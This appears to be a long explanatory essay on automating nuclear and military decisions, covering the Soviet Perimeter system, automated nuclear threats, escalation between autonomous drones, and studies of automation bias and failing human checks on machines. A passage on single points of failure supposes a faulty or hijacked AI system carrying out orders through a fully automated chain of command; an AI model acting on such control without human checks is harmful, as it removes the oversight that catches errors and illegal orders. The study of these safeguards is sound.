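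Tests can also create false confidence, because a successful test is evidence only about what was tested. Eisenhower gave advance authority for nuclear air defence in April 1956, and the Air Force declared the Genie, a nuclear rocket for fighter aircraft, operational on 1 January 1957. The first complete test, from launch to nuclear explosion, took place that July. The Atomic Energy Commission had argued that it was unnecessary because the parts had worked separately. The Genie worked, but the test could not show whether a pilot in a real crisis would fire it at a Soviet bomber or at a lost airliner.

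The last of these choices is whether to switch the system on. Podvig explains that Soviet leaders would first issue a preliminary command, which connected the system so that it could carry a launch order. He thinks the threshold for issuing this command was not prohibitively high, because it was not itself a launch order and the leaders could tell themselves that officers further down would catch any error. But those officers might reasonably take the command as a sign that the leaders had good evidence of an attack. Each group could then be relying on the other to judge whether the attack was real, with neither having done so.

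These earlier choices have an advantage over a decision made in ten seconds, because officials can spend months on the conditions, invite critics and try to fool the sensors. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target did not cover a mistaken launch by people who had the authority to launch.

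### Estimating mistaken responses

The effect of switching a system on only occasionally is easy to overestimate. A rough calculation multiplies three numbers:

mistaken responses per year = false triggers per year × share of the time enabled × share not vetoed

Suppose, with invented figures, that there are two false triggers a year, a crew keeps the system enabled 5 percent of the time, and supervisors veto half of the mistaken responses. There would then be 2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.05 mistaken responses a year, or one every 20 years on average.

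That assumes false triggers are no more common when the system is on. In practice, crews enable such systems mainly in crises, when more aircraft are flying, enemies may be jamming radars and heavy traffic may be overloading communications. If false triggers are ten times as frequent in a crisis, they occur at a rate of 20 a year while the system is on. The system is on for about 18 days a year, so there would be one false trigger a year on average, and half of such triggers would lead to a response.

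| When the system is on | False triggers, annual rate while on | Share of time on | Not vetoed | Mistaken responses a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random times | 2 | 5% | 50% | 0.05 |
| Only in crises | 20 | 5% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Only in crises, with hurried supervisors | 20 | 5% | 80% | 0.8 |

Keeping the system off for 95 percent of the time therefore gives much less protection than it seems to. An engineer could easily miss this by using the average rate of false triggers for the whole year. If the rate is two a year in calm periods and 20 a year in crises, the average is about 2.9. Multiplying that by 5 percent and by a half gives 0.07, about a seventh of the true figure of 0.5.

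These rates might suit a system that fires at aircraft, but they are surely far too high for Perimeter, because several unusual things have to happen together. Barrett cites an estimate that about eight asteroids a year explode somewhere on Earth with at least the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. If only explosions within 100 kilometres of Moscow could set off the sensors, one would happen about every 2,000 years. If the system were on 5 percent of the time, an explosion would coincide with it being on about once every 40,000 years, and communications would still have to fail at the same moment.

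Multiplying small probabilities in this way is valid only if the events are independent. A single nuclear bomb near Moscow, whoever planted it, could both set off the detectors and cut the lines to the leadership. In such a common-cause failure, requiring both conditions is no safer than requiring one.

### Arguments for advance authority

The case for advance authority is strongest for defence against fast missiles, because the alternative is often no defence. If ten missiles approach a ship and a sailor needs 20 seconds to check each one, the checks take more than three minutes. Requiring individual approval then means accepting that some missiles will hit. This may be the right choice in a crowded shipping lane in peacetime, but it would be hard to justify during a naval battle.

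Supporters of nuclear pre-delegation argue that it protects a country from a first strike. An enemy that could prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders might be tempted to try in a crisis. Advance authority removes that temptation because killing the leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. Two American writers on nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have called for an American "dead hand" on these grounds. New weapons such as hypersonic missiles strengthen their argument by shortening the time leaders have to respond.

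A country may be able to retaliate without an automated system, and even with few surviving weapons. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. The country would still need a way for someone to send the order. Commanders authorised in advance can do that, but one of them might misjudge the situation or exceed their orders.

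Perimeter is also an odd example of deterrence, because the Soviet Union kept it secret and a system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it. Barrett suggests that its effect on Soviet generals was more important. If they trusted Perimeter to retaliate after an attack, they had less reason to demand a launch as soon as the radars showed one. At least one school of Western thought therefore considers Perimeter less dangerous than launching on warning, because it would allow leaders to wait for nuclear explosions instead of acting on a warning that a faulty computer chip could produce.

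This may be the best argument for Perimeter, but it depends on leaders actually waiting instead of launching on warning. Suppose that in a severe crisis they have a 1 percent chance of launching on a false warning, and that confidence in Perimeter reduces this to 0.4 percent. The system makes the crisis safer if its chance of a mistaken launch is below 0.6 percent. If the leaders activate Perimeter but remain just as ready to launch on warning, they have added a second way for a mistake to start a war.

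The countries most tempted by risky automation are those that fear losing their ability to retaliate. They may also have the weakest sensors and the fewest backup communication lines, which would make them the least able to make such a system safe.

### Are automated threats more credible?

A government could also automate nuclear use to frighten an opponent. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would destroy the country that made it, because the leader might back down at the last moment. Handing the decision to a computer that is not programmed to back down may make the threat more believable. Strategists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

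In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version, people kept control of the weapons. In the other, artificial intelligence would launch them automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirmed that Putin had given the order.

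| | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO acted | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for NATO action | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower with automation |
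| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. A sentence telling participants that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision may have exaggerated the difference, and Schwartz and Horowitz removed it from the later experiments. The automated threat did not significantly increase support for military spending or reduce support for nuclear disarmament, so it seemed to have fewer drawbacks for the country making it than they had expected.

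The politicians' answers are harder to interpret. Automation made them less willing to defy Putin, although they did not think it made nuclear use more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. Each politician also read both versions, whereas members of the public read only one.

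The experiments support only the conclusion that an automated threat can be more effective than an ordinary one when people believe the machine is on. A real government would have to prove that it is on, and its opponents would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Even in the first experiment, 42 to 47 percent of participants supported defying the threat.

Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems extremely dangerous because automation could increase the risk of nuclear war through technical failure, hacking or decisions too fast for people to correct. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, they warn that states may be tempted to build them anyway. In their experiments, the public thought automation increased the danger of an accident, but the politicians did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have had more faith in the testing a country would do before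 using such a system. If so, the people closest to power may be the most likely to over-trust automation at the testing stage.

The threat also works by removing the human judgement that has caught false alarms in the past. In the Estonian scenario, a report from an early-warning system triggers a nuclear launch, so a false report would cause one even if NATO had decided to give in.

### Escalation between automated forces

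Advance authority becomes harder to judge when both sides use it, because each side's response can trigger the other's. For example, two countries' drones might patrol the same border. One country's drones aim their targeting radars at any aircraft that comes within 20 kilometres, and the other's jam any radar that targets them. The first country's drones treat jamming as an attack and fire, and the second country's drones return fire. If each step takes two seconds, the drones can go from a chance meeting to an exchange of missiles in eight seconds, while a supervisor on either side is still checking the first alert.

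Each rule might seem reasonable to the people who wrote it, and each country might have tested its own drones thoroughly. But neither could have tested them against the other's real rules, which are secret and may change during the crisis. A human veto would help only if it could interrupt the sequence in time. A rule that made the drones withdraw when jammed would probably help more, though a commander might worry that the enemy would learn to drive them away by jamming them.

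Schwartz and Horowitz illustrate the problem of speed with the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. The market recovered, and stock exchanges can halt all trading, but two hostile armed forces have no shared authority that could order both to stop.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, in which a malfunction or error leads a state to do something it did not intend, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that it has crossed the other side's red line. Automated forces could combine the two. One drone might fire because of a software fault, and the other side's drones might respond as intended to what looked like a deliberate attack. Leaders on both sides would learn of the fighting after it had begun, and each would have evidence that the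 other had started it.

Conventional fighting could also affect a nuclear system that neither side meant to involve. Barrett warns that the operators of Perimeter could mistake a cyberattack on Russian communications for a sign of a nuclear strike. If NATO used automated software to choose targets quickly, it might cut several command links before anyone noticed that Russian nuclear forces depended on them. Losing those links should not by itself cause a launch, because Perimeter's sensors would still have to register a nuclear explosion. But it would meet one of the conditions for a launch, and the people who would normally explain what had happened might be unable to get through.

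## How peer supervision and safety culture can be lost

An officer at a warning centre who has stopped looking at the radar may start again when a colleague at the next console asks what it shows. Nuclear forces depend on many exchanges like this. Regulations require some of them, and others are part of a safety culture, meaning shared habits of questioning, reporting errors and putting safety before schedule or rank. If software replaces that colleague, nobody will prompt the officer to check the radar, though the centre may go on producing the same reports.

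### What colleagues do for one another

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together before a critical step can happen. In an American missile launch centre, two officers have to turn keys at the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. For work on the weapons themselves, a U.S. Air Force instruction set up "no-lone zones", where any task needed at least two authorised people who both knew the work well enough to recognise a wrong step. Department of Defense policy also bars people with access to one category of secrets, on ways of defeating a weapon's controls, from two-person teams that could reach a weapon.

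The two-person rule guards against both sabotage and mistakes, and a machine may be better at preventing one than the other. A code lock will stop a lone saboteur who doesn't have the code, but it won't detect that a technician has connected the wrong cable. If machines do the whole task, the danger comes from the people who write and update their software. One programmer with enough access could then do what used to take two officers, unless the rule also covered software changes.

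Members of these teams also monitor one another's fitness for duty. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), commanders continuously judge whether people are fit to work with nuclear weapons or the systems that control them, using drug tests, medical and police records, credit reports and colleagues' observations. Everyone in the programme must report anything about themselves or the others that might make them unreliable. The criteria quoted in President and the Bomb's *DOD Instruction 5210.42* include dependability and mental alertness. Someone on the same shift can judge alertness better than an investigator who reviews a person's background every five years.

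When a person has gone without routine observation for a while, officials have to compensate with measures such as extra interviews, drug screening and credit checks. They would probably need more of these measures if software replaced one officer in each pair, because the remaining officer would lose their closest observer.

Software is screened too. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires hardware and software to be certified before they are used in nuclear operations, and normally requires each nuclear unit to be inspected at least every two years. But coworkers can't notice a software fault the way they might notice that a colleague is ill. Engineers have to search for the fault and know roughly what to look for.

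Cross-checking means comparing one's conclusion with someone else's. It worked during the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because officers at several command posts could compare different data. A machine can replace one of the people and still provide a real check if it draws on other sensors. If machines replace both people, the check depends on how much the machines differ, and two copies of the same program provide little check because they will agree about nearly everything.

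Colleagues can also refuse orders. American service members must obey lawful orders, but they have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes a wider range of resistance, including questioning an order that doesn't fit what a unit can see and deliberately delaying a reckless one.

Nuclear launch crews have less room for dissent than most. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order to launch came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. Launch crews check that an order is authentic, but a fast launch depends on them not debating whether it is wise. So replacing them with machines would probably remove less dissent than replacing the officers who assess warnings or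 the advisers who talk to the president.

Near misses, errors that could have caused harm but did not, are useful only if people report them. Someone has to recognise what almost happened and believe that reporting it will not end their career. Computers keep much fuller records than people do, and fear for a career does not affect what they record. But a log may show only that a display was wrong for six minutes, not that an officer was about to act on it.

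| What colleagues do | If a machine takes over one role | If machines take over the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Act together under the two-person rule | One person still cannot act alone, unless they also control the machine | Protection depends on rules for the people who maintain the software |
| Watch one another's fitness | The remaining person loses their closest observer | Engineers have to look for faults and tampering instead |
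| Cross-check conclusions | A real second opinion, if the machine uses different data | Comparison between machines that may share a fault |
| Refuse or question orders | The remaining person can refuse, if the task needs their consent | Only the refusals that designers have programmed |
| Report near misses | Better records, but only one person to notice the danger | Records remain, and outsiders have to find the danger in them |

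### What a second checker is worth

Suppose a computer's output contains 1,000 errors, and two people each miss 10 percent of the errors they look for. If they work independently, the first misses 100 and the second misses 10 of those, so 1 percent get through. Now suppose the second person accepts the first person's answer without checking half the time. Of the 100 errors the first person missed, the second accepts 50 unchecked and misses 5 of the other 50, so 55 errors, or 5.5 percent, get through.

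In general, if each person misses a share *m* of errors and the second defers in a share *d* of cases, the share that gets through is:

*m* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *m*)

With *m* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, this is 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.055.

Both people may also be looking at the same faulty output. If a shared display doesn't show 100 errors, both will miss those 100, even if they read it carefully and catch all the others.

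| Who checks | Errors missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One person | 100 |
| Two independent people | 10 |
| Two people, the second deferring half the time | 55 |
| Three people, the second and third each deferring half the time | 30 |
| Two people relying on a display that hides 100 errors | 100 |

Adding people is an inefficient way to make up for deference. At this rate, it would take five people to do slightly better than two independent ones.

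Replacing the first person with a machine can still be an improvement. If the machine misses only 2 percent of errors and the second person defers to it half the time, 11 errors get through, about as many as with two independent people. Even if the second person always defers, 20 get through, far fewer than the 55 that two people miss when one often defers to the other. But if an enemy has found a way to fool the machine, a person who always defers to it provides no protection.

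### Does a second person correct over-trust?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 144 students in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). They reused Skitka's flight task, in which the automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Forty-eight students flew alone, and the other 96 flew in two-person crews. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

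According to Skitka's report to NASA, having a second person made no significant difference to how many events were missed or how many wrong instructions were followed. The averages were 1.85 missed events out of six and 3.25 wrong instructions followed out of six. A second person could have helped, because two people have twice as many chances to notice a problem and people often try harder at simple tasks when someone else is present. But people may also make less effort in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing.

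If people working alone miss about 31 percent of such events, two independent people should both miss only about 10 percent, or 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each size, a modest benefit from the co-pilot could have gone undetected, but one that large would probably have shown up. However, the co-pilots were busy with sums, so they were more like colleagues with other work than dedicated checkers.

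The same experiment tested whether training changed people's behaviour. Students told they could check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must check followed 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. Explaining automation bias and the two kinds of error reduced the number to 2.59 but did not reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no effect.

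In 2001, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published a companion study of professional pilots in a NASA simulator. Automation bias persisted there too, but because every pilot flew in a crew of two, the study cannot show how many more mistakes each would have made alone.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, the psychologist Dietlind Cymek, with Jahn and Manzey, had 36 people do several tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant control room, including checking a highly reliable automated process. Cymek's later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) tested directly for social loafing. Some people did such checks alone and others shared them with a partner. Those who shared the job and expected only the team's results to count made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer of the automation's failures. Even with both partners' results combined, the teams did no better than one person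 alone.

The loss disappeared when people expected feedback on their own performance. They then checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. Boredom with monitoring a machine is unlikely to explain team failures alone, since the job was equally boring with and without the feedback.

Later results were more favourable to second checkers. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search 320 simulated mammograms for a rare letter E hidden in visual noise. In the first experiment, 60 people worked either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors who could not see each other's results. People working alone found 40 percent of the targets, while pairs found 71 percent. There was no sign of loafing, since two people who each independently find 40 percent should together find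 64 percent. Pairs also raised three false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors spent about seven seconds on each image, compared with nearly nine for first inspectors, who knew someone would see their work. But the second inspectors found about as many of the unmarked targets as people working alone did, and pairs still found 67 percent. An earlier study, in which people had other tasks at the same time, found a large drop in checking when the second person could see a reliable partner's decisions.

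Cymek's inspectors worked separately on unconnected computers, and she combined their results afterwards, so the experiments measured what people do when they believe they have a partner. Two officers in a warning centre also talk to each other, and one could persuade the other to correct a mistake or to make one.

### Working beside a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people also put in less effort when their partner is a robot. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked parts and bad soldering. Half of them worked alone. The others received boards that a robotic arm appeared to have already inspected and marked, and they were supposed to find any defects it had missed. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 boards and missed five on the last 80.

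People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, compared with 3.3 for people with the robot. Both groups searched about 90 percent of each image, took about the same time and said they had tried hard. Based on the missed defects, Cymek and colleagues suggest that people with the robot looked without paying full attention, though the experiment did not measure mental effort. If so, a supervisor could see an officer open the radar picture on every shift and still not know whether the officer was taking it in.

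People working alone missed about 15 percent of the five defects, and people working with the robot missed 34 percent. The formula for deference gives the higher rate if people with the robot skipped about 22 percent of their checks and did the rest normally.

Even so, the robot helped a lot overall. It found 91 of the 96 defects, and people found most of the rest, so together they found about 98 percent, compared with about 80 percent for people working alone. That comparison is useful for deciding whether to buy the robot, but the five defects it missed matter more when judging whether the human inspector is still a good safeguard.

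### Can organisations make redundancy work?

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, asked how aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres could run dangerous operations with so few serious accidents. Their explanation became known as high-reliability theory. In these organisations, leaders put safety first, staff train constantly, and several people watch for the same problem. Authority also moves to whoever sees the danger, so even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck can stop an aircraft from landing.

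The sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that one failure quickly leads to the next. Adding a safety device also adds a part that can fail. In 1966, at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, a metal plate that engineers had installed for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

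In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared high reliability theory and Charles Perrow's normal accident theory with the history of American nuclear weapons, and concluded that Perrow's explained more of it. In one of his cases, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. The guard shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

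A supporter of high-reliability theory could point out that somebody did stop the fighters. Sagan would reply that the alarm system meant to protect the weapons had created the danger, and that stopping the fighters at the last moment took some luck.

Sagan later described three ways in which backups can make an organisation less safe. The backups may share a fault, people may leave the work to one another, and managers who feel protected may take bigger risks. Cymek's 2018 experiments measured the second of these. Nobody seems to have measured how much more risk military commanders take when they feel protected, but a commander who believes that software has already checked every target might allow officers ten minutes for a review that used to take an hour.

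Secrecy makes these problems harder to correct. A unit that admits a mistake with nuclear weapons may have its commander removed, and a classified account of the mistake may never reach other units that could repeat it. With automated systems, trade secrets and opaque models may also prevent users from learning how a system failed elsewhere.

The safety record cannot settle the dispute over whether the system is very safe or the world has been lucky. There has been no accidental nuclear war since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. But if the risk has been constant, 77 years without one are compatible with a risk as high as 3.8 percent a year, at the 95 percent confidence level.

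### Minot and Malmstrom

Two American scandals show why machines shouldn't be compared with an ideal team of people. On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached 12 cruise missiles to a B-52 bomber that was due to fly them to Louisiana for retirement. All 12 should have had dummy warheads, but six had nuclear ones. The staff who took the missiles out of storage, the crew who towed them to the aircraft, the loaders and the aircraft's navigator were all required to check them. The navigator examined only the missiles under one wing, which had the dummy warheads.

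The bomber flew to Louisiana the next day, and about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that nuclear warheads had left storage. For much of that time, the warheads did not have the guards that nuclear weapons require. If four groups each independently missed one such error in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. But even without a computer telling them that the warheads were dummies, each group could assume that the people before it had done their job, so once the first check failed, the later ones became less likely to happen.

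The other scandal was cheating by the officers who would launch the missiles. In January 2014 the Air Force announced that launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to monthly proficiency tests, some by text message. It eventually implicated about 90 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers, either for cheating or for knowing about it and keeping quiet. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders treated anything short of a perfect score as a failure, and scores affected promotion.

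These officers had gone through the reliability programme, which required them to report one another, but reporting a friend would have damaged the friend's career and probably the reporter's too. The scandal showed that a rule requiring peers to report problems can fail in half of a unit at once, while their superiors see excellent test scores. It did not show that any of the officers would have mishandled a launch order, and Air Force leaders insisted that the weapons had remained safe.

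The scandals also make it harder to blame automation for every decline in checking. If Minot had introduced an AI system in 2006, investigators in 2007 might well have blamed it for the airmen's carelessness.

### Lost skill

Requiring officers to check the machine can overcome complacency, but it does not help if they have lost the skill to check. Suppose an officer has not interpreted raw radar data for three years because the computer does it. When an alarm sounds, the officer remembers being trained to be sceptical and opens the radar picture, but cannot tell whether the marks on it are missiles.

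Stein warns of what he calls organisational skill atrophy, in which an organisation may keep producing as many reviews as before while its staff lose the ability to recognise a bad one. His example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice affected the speed sensors, and the crew did not take the actions needed to recover. Stein adds that automation bias alone does not explain the crash, and that there is little direct evidence so far about AI in nuclear safety reviews.

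Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, extend the argument to moral judgement. They follow Aristotle in holding that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating about particular cases, much as they become brave by doing brave things. A commander who repeatedly defers to a machine gets less of this practice, even if every recommendation is good. Ringquist and Thompson also think a commander who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence.

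The argument is philosophical, and a commander's practical wisdom seems hard to measure. A researcher could at least measure whether officers who have used targeting software for a year are worse at spotting unlawful targets without it. They might instead be better, since officers who no longer spend all day sorting reports may have more time to think about difficult cases.

### AI and groupthink

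Groupthink occurs when members of a close group keep doubts to themselves to preserve agreement. AI could make it worse by giving every member the same starting point. Suppose a president asks three advisers whether an enemy's troop movements are a bluff. They write separate memos, but all three have used the same model to summarise the intelligence. If they agree, the president may think three people reached the same conclusion independently, when their agreement may come mostly from the shared model.

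*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) calls this "algorithmic monoculture" and argues that shared AI systems reduce the diversity of thinking that commanders need to recognise deception and surprise. The danger is a form of common-cause failure, as when two people read the same faulty display. An enemy who learned how to fool the model could mislead all three advisers at once.

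Pogrebna and Paul's workshop offers limited evidence for this, since groups there tended to treat AI output as confirmation of what they already thought. The workshop doesn't show whether AI makes groupthink worse than it was before. American and British intelligence agencies wrongly concluded in 2002, without using language models, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. A model that gave each adviser the best argument against their own view might have helped. AI's effect on groupthink depends largely on whether advisers use one model or several, and on whether they form an opinion before consulting one.

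### Single points of failure

Torges, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, considers what happens when machines replace subordinates. An army turns an order such as "take this island" into thousands of smaller orders, and people at each level can question the orders they receive. Torges argues that this independence is a safeguard, because if a general goes mad or an enemy forges an order, the mistake does not automatically reach every soldier.

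Machines could remove that protection one level at a time. A pilot might direct several drones in place of human wingmen. Another machine might then direct the drones while the pilot gives it a broad objective, and so on up the chain of command. In the extreme case, one person commands a force that carries out every order faithfully, so a hacker, coup plotter or faulty AI system would need to gain control only at the top.

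The more people an illegal order requires, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse. Suppose each person has a 1 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. If the order requires 1,000 people, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If it requires only five, that chance is about 95 percent.

Real soldiers are much less independent than this. They are influenced by one another and by their officers, so a thousand of them may all obey, and one refusal may not stop the order. The calculation also assumes that machines never refuse. Torges acknowledges that designers could make machines refuse orders on narrow grounds such as legality, but expects commanders to resist measures that limit their own power. Commanders have good reason to want protection against forged orders, but much less reason to want a machine that can reject genuine ones.

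This part of the argument is plausible but untested, because no army is automated to that extent. It also applies unevenly to nuclear weapons. The American president can already order a launch without anyone else's agreement, so there is a single point of failure at the top. People further down mostly contribute doubt about the evidence. In 1983, for example, Petrov told his superiors that the warning was false, rather than refusing an order.

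### What machines can add

Some of the strongest protections on nuclear weapons are already machines. The safety manual describes coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a warhead without the right code. Intercontinental missiles need a coded input before launch, and so do the arming circuits of bombs and cruise missiles on strategic bombers. These devices apply the same rule at any hour, and a colonel cannot override them by giving an order. They also don't skip a check, as a person might, on the assumption that someone else has already done it.

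A machine could also have caught the mistake at Minot. If every warhead had carried an electronic tag, and the storage gate had stayed shut whenever it detected a nuclear warhead without a matching transfer order, the missiles would probably have stayed in storage. The gate would not have needed anything like modern AI. It would have checked the warheads independently by reading their tags, while the airmen were relying on one another.

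More capable systems could take on other parts of a colleague's role. Software might compare every intelligence summary with its sources, or flag a target that has not been photographed in ten years. It could also record which officers had opened the radar picture, so that they expected feedback on their own checking, as in Cymek's more successful teams. But the robot experiment suggests that such a record could miss inattention, because people kept opening the images after they had apparently stopped paying full attention.

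Machines that enforce a procedure are safest when the rule is simple and someone can test it. A lock can check whether a code is correct, but not whether the order is sane or the reported attack is real. Even the gate at Minot would depend on a person putting the right tag on each warhead. If the airmen came to trust the gate and stopped checking the warheads, one wrong tag could let a nuclear weapon pass unnoticed.

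## Which safeguards keep human checks working

Anyone choosing a safeguard against automation bias needs to know how the safeguard can fail as well as how it should work. Researchers have tried changing what people see on the screen, how they train and what they are held accountable for, and governments have added rules and pledges. Most of the trials again used students or online volunteers, so the comparisons are more informative than the exact percentages.

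### Judging before seeing the advice

The officer at the warning centre could record their own interpretation of the raw radar picture before the computer's assessment appears, which would make any disagreement obvious. Psychologists call a step like this a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

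Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an early trial with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others saw both only after giving an answer, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

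When the AI was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion right away picked the same wrong ingredient 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people in the forcing designs. People with no AI did best on these meals, finding the right ingredient 49 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people in the forcing designs and 8 percent for those shown the suggestion right away. Across all the meals, forcing made no significant difference to accuracy (57 percent against 56), which suggests that people lost about as much by doubting good advice as they gained by rejecting bad advice.

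Participants who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An armed force that chose software based on operators' preferences might therefore choose the version that made them least careful.

A more recent trial found a clearer benefit from judging first. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), trainee teachers in China chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. When the recommendation was misleading, the odds of a fully correct answer were 1.9 times as high for trainees who judged first as for those who saw the recommendation first. When the recommendation was good, there was no significant difference, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out that judging first made a correct answer substantially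 less likely.

That drawback could come from people defending their first answer. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, one group saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their first answer. They kept their correct answer 84 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, but they also kept their wrong answer 41 percent of the time when the AI was right. Their overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice in the usual way.

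An officer who records a judgement before seeing the software's assessment needs evidence that the software has not already interpreted. If the software has removed signals that it wrongly classified as noise, the officer's first judgement will reflect that mistake. Radar also detects missiles several minutes after satellites do, so the officer's first entry may have to be "can't tell yet".

### Showing uncertainty, sources and reasons

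A display of the machine's confidence should help people judge when to check more carefully. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs flagged when the AI was unsure, but it worked no better than the design with only an explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier work in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the wording. The framing of an error rate can also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told some people what percentage of an AI's medical recommendations were wrong and others what percentage were right. Emphasising the errors protected people better from the AI's mistakes.

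A confidence figure can still mislead if it stays high when the machine is wrong. A warning computer trained on simulated attacks might report 97 percent confidence in its assessment of a signal unlike any in its training data. Engineers can check its confidence figures against ordinary launches, but that doesn't show whether they are reliable during an attack.

Sources let people check an answer against something other than the machine. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with a language model's answers. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

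| What came with the answer | Agreed when the answer was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, but most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers disappeared when an explanation was also given. The wrong answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

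Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for people who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to look and those who didn't. The sources in the study were also real and mostly accurate, whereas an intelligence officer might find a citation to a genuine report that doesn't support the sentence it follows.

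Explanations did help when they contained a visible contradiction. In one, the model answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70 percent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 percent when it was consistent. A better model would probably contradict itself less often, leaving readers fewer clues to its remaining errors.

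An AI's written reasoning may also weaken the advantage of expertise. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors followed an AI's wrong labels less often than members of the public did (66 percent versus 76 percent). When the AI gave written reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

Software can also display the separate assessments behind its conclusion. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people who judged used-car prices. An AI assessed each car from its photographs and from its specifications, then combined the two. The researchers set its final advice to be right 75 percent of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement gave no information about accuracy.

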